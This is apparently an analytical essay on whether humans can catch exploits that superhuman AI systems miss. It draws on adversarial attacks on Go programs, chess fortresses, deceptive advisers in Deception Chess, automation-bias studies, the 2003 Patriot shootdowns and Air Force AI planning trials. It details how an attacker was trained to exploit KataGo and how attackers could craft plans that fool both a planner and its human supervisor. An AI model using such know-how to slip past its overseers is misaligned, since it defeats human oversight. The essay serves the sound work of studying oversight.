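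The transplant work does not fit the sequence, because the algorithm was already stronger than the experts and still gained from them. But that gain may be temporary. If the experts helped because they noticed something missing from the algorithm's data, adding it would remove their advantage.

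## Who can catch an exploit that a superhuman system misses?

A doctor who reports that a patient looks grey gives the AI new information. In the board game Go, both players can see everything, yet a program far stronger than any human can overlook a threat that looks obvious to a human expert. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

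In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, but a novice could beat their program.

### How the attacker learned to win

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluation with a search through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues trained a new network from scratch by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. This network learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

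When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program trained by self-play normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves, which would have worked poorly here. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against versions that searched more before each move. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not inspect the network's internal numbers, so it had no more access than anyone who can run a copy of the program.

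In the first exploit, the attacker set up positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost on points. Go players may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test. Training against this protected version produced an attacker with a different exploit.

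One game shows how the new exploit works. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group in one corner that appeared "dead", or unable to avoid capture. As KataGo surrounded this group, its own stones formed a closed loop. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the loop from the outside, while the "dead" stones held the inside. KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move at any time until move 189, when the attacker closed the trap. By then the loop was so large that losing it decided the game.

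In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that networks like his have trouble judging whether a looped group is safe. Such groups are rare in normal play, so few would have come up while KataGo trained against itself.

More search helped only to some extent. In the table, each search step adds one position to the tree of continuations that KataGo considers.

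| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps per move. At ten million steps, each move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker used only 600 steps per move, and its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

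### Why a rating can't show the weakness

Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent must be strong. The attacker scored 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 steps, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with only 512 steps would be more than 600 points above the world's top-rated human. Adding the two gaps would put the attacker at least 1,200 points above that player and give it an expected score of 0.999 against them.

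The attacker plays like a beginner. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and nearly any human who knows the game beats the attacker. Because these results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a single rating for each player cannot represent them.

Playing against itself did not protect KataGo, even though its opponent was always as strong as it was. The opponent had the same blind spot, so neither side had a reason to build a loop and attack it.

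### Using the trick, beating it and spotting it

The Go result, often cited as proof that humans can see what a superhuman system misses, combines three claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Humans can carry out the exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the Go server KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it a head start of three, five and finally nine stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 steps per move. Other people have since used the method against several top programs.

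Pelrine's games followed a plan that a person can remember. He built a small group, let the program surround it, surrounded the resulting loop, and secured the capture before the program reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. But he learned the plan from a machine. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before their program found it.

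Humans can also beat the attacker. An author who was a novice at Go beat its strongest version by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers then let the public play it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker was still predicting its human opponents' replies as if they were KataGo, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped it much, because it also did badly against unfamiliar versions of KataGo.

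The evidence that a human supervisor could have warned KataGo in time is only an expert's opinion. A strong player on the team reviewed a game KataGo had lost and judged that anyone at its normal level would consider the saving moves trivial, and that even someone with a few months' experience might find them. That is believable, but the expert knew that KataGo had lost and which group to look at. A supervisor during the game would see a 99% chance of winning reported by a program that had beaten every professional.

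The novice's wins don't settle this either, because the novice chose every move and never had to overrule a stronger partner. In a direct test, observers would watch a mix of ordinary games and games against the attacker, without knowing which was which, and could interrupt KataGo. The researchers would then count how many losing moves and how many good moves the observers stopped.

Observers who knew about the trap would probably do well. In the game described above, they would have had more than 100 moves to notice the encirclement. Loops are also rare in ordinary games, so a surrounded loop is a much better reason to override a strong machine than a general feeling that something is wrong. The observers would only need to point at the group and ask for it to be defended, without finding the best move themselves. Observers who had never heard of the trap might well assume that KataGo had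 calculated everything.

### Trying to repair KataGo

KataGo would not need an observer if it could learn to recognise the trap. In December 2022, its official training began to include games that started with the trap already under way. These were only 0.08% of its training games, but they protected KataGo against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network searching 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network. The attacker won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was now searching 4,096 steps per move.

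In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own training on prepared positions, which had continued and expanded. For another, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of its three games against professionals.

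New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Exploit | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 network | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 network | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Loop, last attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
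| Nine-round arms race | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Loop, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift exploit, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. This revives a dead group of the attacker's stones. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

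The other exploits were all variations on the loop, differing in size, position and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues point out that these differences are subtle to a human and barely change how hard the trap is to avoid. A person who understands why a surrounded loop is in danger can apply the idea to other shapes. KataGo learned to handle the shapes in its training but still failed on others.

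The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table did well against the survivor of the arms race at 512 steps but won almost nothing at 4,096. During the race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become secure if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, or if it could keep learning while an opponent was probing it. Their results run only to May 2024, so they don't cover KataGo's later networks. They do show that a defender should test a fix against a newly trained attacker, because a weakness can remain after the original attack stops working.

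### Fortresses and Penrose's puzzle

Chess players used similar tricks against engines for decades. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by blocking the position and sacrificing material until the engine tried too hard to win. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a paper on chess and creativity, mentions this game and notes that such successes became less common as engines improved.

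The longest-lasting blind spot involves fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has an unbreakable defence. An engine that counts material and searches a limited number of moves ahead finds a large advantage and no immediate draw, while a person may see that the stronger side can never make progress.

Roger Penrose, the British mathematician and physicist, devised two well-known puzzles of this kind. In one, White has a king and five pawns, while Black has a king, five pawns, a knight and three bishops. All the pawns are blocked, and Black's pawns shut in the knight and two bishops. The third bishop can move freely, but only on light squares, and White's pawns all stand on dark ones. White can draw by moving the king back and forth. Penrose argued that human thought is not entirely algorithmic, and he offered a puzzle of this type as a way to learn what is special about the human brain.

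Zahavy and colleagues assembled 53 positions based on the two puzzles and on other fortresses. A program earned a point for each position it evaluated close to the correct result, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 scored 32%, the much newer Stockfish 15 scored 57%, and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses, scored 58%. With two minutes, Crystal scored 54% and Stockfish 15 only 42%, so the extra code helped more when time was short.

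These scores show that engines have improved a good deal, though the versions tested had not fully solved fortresses. Later releases of Stockfish may do better. The scores also overstate the practical importance of the weakness, because chess players chose or composed these positions to confuse computers. And a wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move. In the Penrose position above, White has only two legal moves and both draw. The error would hurt an engine's result only if the engine could have avoided the fortress, or aimed for one to save a lost game.

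Zahavy and colleagues also showed that machines can learn these positions. They trained a version of AlphaZero by having it play itself from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its score on the fortress set rose from under 4% to 96%. The low starting score came from a program with reduced training, and AlphaZero scored 41% in another test in the same paper. The result counts against Penrose's view, since a program found the answers by trial and error.

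The program's training did not carry over to other kinds of fortress. When the researchers trained it on a random two-thirds of the positions, it solved 88% of the rest, which included close variations of the ones it had seen. When they instead held back one of Penrose's puzzles and all its variations, it solved only 12% of them. Similarly, training a Go program on known traps gave it poor protection against new ones.

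Human guidance has helped engines with fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested versions of Leela on a set of them. Even the best version left some unsolved after a million search steps. The results improved when he considered several of the engine's preferred moves instead of just the first, and guided it through the stages of the position. Human players in centaur teams helped their engines in much the same way, by choosing which line to examine.

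### Could another machine do the checking?

A human checker has to compete with a second machine, which is faster and does not tire. The simplest candidate is the same program with more time to search. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 steps, had made the move that lost the game. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million steps per move, and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search exposes some traps, but an attacker trained against a deep search learns to set traps that are harder to find this way.

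A team of different programs might do better than one program searching for longer. Zahavy and colleagues built such a team from ten versions of AlphaZero that shared one network, with an extra input telling the network which player it was. One player was trained only to win. The other nine also earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The size of the bonus depended on

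1 − (D/ℓ)³

where D is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and ℓ is a target distance. The bonus shrinks to zero as D approaches ℓ and becomes a penalty beyond it, so the players had a reason to be different but no reason to play absurdly.

The team played ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, each side moving in about a tenth of a second. The player trained only to win was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, about two-thirds of the way to the 60 that a perfect choice would have given. But the choice relied on the players' results in many other games from the same openings against the same opponent, and no such record would exist for an enemy using a new trick.

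On puzzles, the team had no record to use, so it had to choose a player from the players' own search results, which mostly meant trusting a confident player. The table gives the share of puzzles solved with the longest search.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player trained only to win | Team, choosing for itself | Team, with a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts found hard for engines | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
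| 15 difficult puzzles with several steps | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| 53 fortress positions | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |

The team did better than its strongest player on the enthusiasts' puzzles but not on the other two sets, even though other members sometimes had the right answer. Like the centaurs that Shoresh and Loewenstein built from Maia and Leela, the team had good ideas available, but its arbiter couldn't identify them.

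The ten players also tended to fail on the same fortress positions. Even with a perfect choice of player for each position, the team failed on 45% of them, because all ten players were wrong. Suppose that nine of the players could each solve only 30% of the positions, that the tenth failed on 49.7%, and that their errors were independent. All ten would then fail together on 0.497 × 0.7⁹, or about 2%. The researchers had trained the players to differ, but they differed in where they put their pieces, which evidently did not make them fail on different positions.

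Go programs from separate developers share a blind spot too. People have used loop attacks successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had a different type of network and learned only from its own games, yet it lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, the training method all these programs share.

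A second Go program might rarely fall into the trap and still fail to recognize it on the board, which a checker has to do. The original attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, but it was predicting their moves with KataGo's network, so its plans often went wrong before the trap was complete. Pelrine, who adjusted his play to his opponent, beat Leela Zero.

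A second machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a checker. Suppose an enemy has fooled the main system in 100 positions, and the checker is wrong in 5% of all positions. The checker would miss about five of these traps if its errors were independent of the main system's. But if it learned in the same way as the main system, it might miss 80 and still have an overall error rate of 5%, because such traps hardly ever occur in ordinary tests.

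People may have an advantage in catching these exploits because they learned differently from machines. In image recognition, Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a machine share fewer errors than two machines do. A person is also harder to train against. The Go attacker needed an unchanging copy of KataGo to play repeatedly, and it could have trained the same way against KataGo and a machine checker together. An attacker can't make such a copy of a particular human supervisor, although it could look for errors that most people make.

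The best machine for catching an exploit may be the attacker itself. In the passing exploit, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, while the attacker's network estimated the attacker's chance at 98.6%. The attacker won 98.8% of those games. A network that has trained on the trap can evaluate it accurately, so a developer could train attackers against its own system and use them to detect exploits. Each attacker would recognise only the kinds of trap it had learned. Still, a program discovered the loop exploit after human players had missed it for years, which suggests using machines to search for new exploits and people to recognise variations of known ones.

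### Advisers who may be lying

A person who relies on several machine checkers has to decide which to believe, and one of them might be deceptive. Deception Chess, a small series of online games, explored this problem with human advisers. Stronger players recommended moves to a weaker player and explained their reasoning, but some of them wanted the weaker player to lose. The weaker player chose the moves.

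*Deception Chess* describes a first game in which the player faced the engine Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two dishonest ones. Another person assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private. The organiser did not let the player watch the advisers play beforehand to find out who was reliable, because people who depend on advanced AI might have no safe way to run such a trial.

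One of the dishonest advisers later described how he gave himself away. He suggested a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately called terrible. He felt unable to withdraw it, because nobody had shown a concrete refutation and an honest adviser would not have given in so easily. By then the player hardly trusted him anyway. Another participant replied that an honest adviser could have stood by the suggestion and still offered an acceptable alternative.

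The games are too few, and too loosely controlled, to measure how well people detect deception. If the player loses to a stronger engine, the cause may be the bad advice or the engine's strength. One reader proposed using an opponent weaker than the player, since a loss would then be much harder to explain without the deception. Another limitation is that the advisers were human, and the player could follow their arguments well enough to find one unconvincing. A superhuman adviser could give excellent advice for most of a game and save its one bad recommendation for a position the player could not check.

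## Would a human supervisor notice in time and be right to override?

A supervisor watching a planner, unlike an expert reviewing a lost game, doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong. As an invented example, a planner recommends sending a reserve brigade across a bridge because reports show the far bank almost empty. The enemy has learned from earlier battles that the planner does this whenever reports thin out, and has hidden its forces to create that picture. To prevent the loss, a supervisor has to do four things in order:

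- notice that this plan, among many that look much the same, deserves a closer look;
- understand it well enough to see that the empty bank could be bait;
- believe that judgement over a system that is usually right;
- stop the order while stopping it still helps.

Failing at any of the four steps lets the plan through, so the chances multiply. If the supervisor succeeds at each step 84% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, they stop the plan about 50% of the time (0.84⁴). If fatigue cuts the first step to 40% and the other three stay at 84%, the overall rate falls to 24%.

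### What false alarms cost

A supervisor who looks for traps will also reject some sound plans. Let p be the share of plans that an enemy is exploiting, c the share of those that the supervisor catches, and f the share of sound plans that the supervisor wrongly rejects. H is the harm avoided by stopping an exploited plan, and W is the loss from rejecting a sound one. Having someone override the planner pays, compared with always accepting its plans, if

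p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × W

or, rearranged,

H/W > (1 − p) × f / (p × c)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 plans are being exploited, and the supervisor catches half of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound plans. The supervisor would then make 50 correct overrides and 495 mistaken ones. Overriding would reduce total harm only if following an exploited plan does more than 9.9 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

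| Plans exploited | Exploited plans caught | Sound plans rejected | Break-even ratio (H/W) | Overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 5.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 39.6 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 99.9 | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.9 | 53% |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% helps more than raising the catch rate from 50% to 90%, because sound plans far outnumber exploited ones. The table also shows that a supervisor can be worth having while being wrong in ten overrides out of eleven, provided a trap does more than 9.9 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That ratio is easy to reach if the trap would destroy a brigade and a wrong rejection causes an hour's delay, but not if that hour loses the battle.

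An organisation can also lower W by giving the supervisor a milder option than rejecting a plan. Holding the brigade short of the bridge while a drone checks the far bank disrupts the operation less than cancelling the move, so the supervisor can tolerate more false alarms.

### An enemy who knows about the check

The calculation treats the share of exploited plans as fixed, but the enemy chooses when to attack. If G is the enemy's gain from a successful exploit and K its loss when the supervisor catches one, an attempt pays when

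(1 − c) × G > c × K

If no one supervises the planner, c is zero, and any exploit that would gain the enemy something is worth trying. If a supervisor catches half of all attempts, an attempt is worthwhile only if G is larger than K. K could be substantial, since a failed attempt may expose the enemy's forces and reveal the exploit to people who can repair the planner.

A supervisor can therefore prevent attacks that never appear in any record. The next table assumes, again for illustration, that an enemy would exploit 5% of an unguarded planner's plans and the supervisor wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The last column compares having the supervisor with leaving the planner unguarded.

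| Enemy's response to the supervisor | Plans exploited | Caught | Break-even ratio (H/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 5% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Attacks less often | 1% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Looks for plans that fool both, and finds few | 2% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Looks for plans that fool both, and finds as many as before | 5% | 10% | 9.5 |

In the second row, only one override in eleven is correct, as in the earlier example. Anyone judging the supervisor by that record would underestimate the benefit, because most of it comes from the attacks the enemy gave up.

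The last two rows are less reassuring. The Go attacker was trained only against KataGo, so its training didn't reward hiding the trap from people. An enemy who expects a human check will prefer plans that look sensible to a trained officer as well as to the planner. Whether the check still helps depends on how hard such plans are to find. An enemy could also cause false alarms by making sound plans look like traps, until the supervisor rejects too many of them or stops objecting.

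Keeping the supervisor secret would not avoid the problem. An enemy who doesn't know about the supervisor won't plan to fool them, but won't be deterred by them either.

### Do people accept bad advice?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which raises the number of false alarms.

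*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a national security setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

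People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

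The curve measures willingness to switch, which is not quite the same as automation bias, because it counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The participants also had little skill at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so following an adviser was a reasonable choice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a person could check the answer by eye, the estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets resisted bad advice better even though they had more correct answers to abandon, since they scored 77% in practice and the public scored 52%.

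Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar. The cadets were also all Americans who had chosen a military career, and none had yet served as an officer. The experiment tested only errors of commission, but an exploited planner would also cause errors of omission because it would raise no alarm.

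Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups ignored correct advice in about 44–45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. That comparison is doubtful because the cadets' 516 trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The total is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524).

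Another result matters more for catching exploits. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Although it is normally sensible to trust a well-tested system more, a planner with a hidden weakness could have an excellent test record, and an officer who relied on that record would trust the planner even while the weakness was being exploited.

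A reliable machine may also make its supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a planner could therefore lower both the share of bad plans and the supervisor's chance of catching one. Both changes raise the break-even ratio in the formula above.

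### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as having automated operations with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

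*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened to that override. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, led a review of the shootdowns. In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew were allowed to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before someone had taken a second look. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F-18 instead.

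The commanders had noticed a problem and doubted the machine, which are two of the harder steps. Their check failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what his order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence looked clear only afterwards and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

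Requiring approval would not have been enough either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a wrongly identified track. According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Operators had learned to react fast and not to question the system, and its success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to their trust in it.

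The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching a system that almost always works and then stepping in suddenly. He had warned the Army about this kind of failure in an unpublished 1992 paper.

Other explanations put less weight on the operators. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that the way the military buys software leads to accidents. If operators first try a system during final testing, it is too late to change a confusing display or a basic design choice. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a brief by the advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that design choices made before a weapon is used largely determine whether people can oversee it. Hawley's account supports both the operator and the design explanations. The crews trusted the system too much,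 and its automatic mode gave them few chances to intervene. Better training alone would not have fixed the design problem.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. If it had, this blanket override could have done far more harm than the two mistakes.

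A navy crew had made the opposite error in 1988. The Aegis air defence system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expecting an attack, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They shot the airliner down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the Navy, unlike the Army, trained its crews to be sceptical of the machine. That scepticism helps only if people under stress can tell when the machine is right.

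These cases concern identifying aircraft in seconds or minutes. An officer reviewing a plan may have hours, which makes the last of the four steps easier. The second step is probably harder, because a plan can contain hundreds of assumptions, while a radar track involves only a few.

### Losing the skill to object

A supervisor who rarely plans without help may lose the knowledge needed to see what is wrong with a plan. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 raised this concern in aviation. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall that they failed to recognise. Poor cockpit design contributed by giving them too many confusing warnings. But automation had also made such emergencies rare, so pilots had little practice handling them.

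The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

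The fall may not be due to AI. The study was not randomized, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. It also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced growths found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

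There is a plausible mechanism, though. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths for them. If that habit persisted after the AI was turned off, they would fail to notice some growths in the first place.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

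| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after the AI was removed almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two did the same.

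Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may have been temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a moderate decline, since the 95% range for experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

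Like the Polish doctors, a military supervisor would use the machine most days and need independent judgement on those same days. If the loss is temporary, regular planning exercises without AI might limit it. Hawley warns that routine practice is not enough, because the situations that require a person to intervene are unusual and hard to simulate. The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its Patriot training, but crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

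### Learning from the machine

Working with a strong machine can also teach people something new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero and illustrated each one with positions. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving others like them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what humans already knew but is still within human reach.

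This is encouraging for the second step of a catch, because an officer who understands why a planner prefers one plan can judge that plan better. But four players are a small sample, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is easier than recognising when the concept applies in a game.

Learning a machine's concepts could make a person worse at supervising it. The grandmasters learned to see positions more as AlphaZero does, which helps where AlphaZero is right. If they also picked up its mistakes, they would object less often when an objection was needed. To catch traps, a supervisor would do better to study where the machine fails, as Kellin Pelrine did with KataGo.

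## What have militaries found when testing human–AI planning teams?

Software can now draft military plans far faster than officers can. In one US Air Force trial, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. But the results published so far do not compare officers using a tool with the same tool working alone, and the accounts of the trials mention no opponent who tried to exploit the software.

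### The first two DASH experiments

The trials are part of a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each runs for about two weeks in Las Vegas. Programmers build tools for a particular planning task, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, test them in a simulated conflict. The Air Force has divided the process of command into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each early experiment tested one.

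The first, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions are possible, permitted and desirable in a given situation, from striking an enemy to resupplying a friendly unit. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without help, then a similar one with the new tools. Their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software made about as many errors as people did.

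Because everyone worked unaided first, some of the extra speed may have come from practice. The results also combine a time saving for people using the tools with an error rate for the software's own answers. In Henley's account, the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported this as a doubling of the number of problems people could handle, which would be a result about the team. Neither article gives an error rate for battle managers using the tools, so we can't tell whether they caught the software's mistakes.

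The second experiment, in July 2025, tested tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team built the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave DefenseScoop one set of figures, and Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the programme, gave another in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

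| | Speed | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Ohlund | 16 times faster | 30 times as many |
| Claude | 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes (120 times faster) | 10 instead of 3 (about 3 times as many) |

The two men may have been describing different measurements, such as the speed of the software and the speed of the people using it. Without a published method, we can't reconcile the figures, though either set would represent a large gain.

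More options are not always more useful. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so the battle manager has to rely on the software to rank them. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. At that rate, about 90 plans in a list of 300 would be invalid, and the harm would depend on how many of them ranked near the top.

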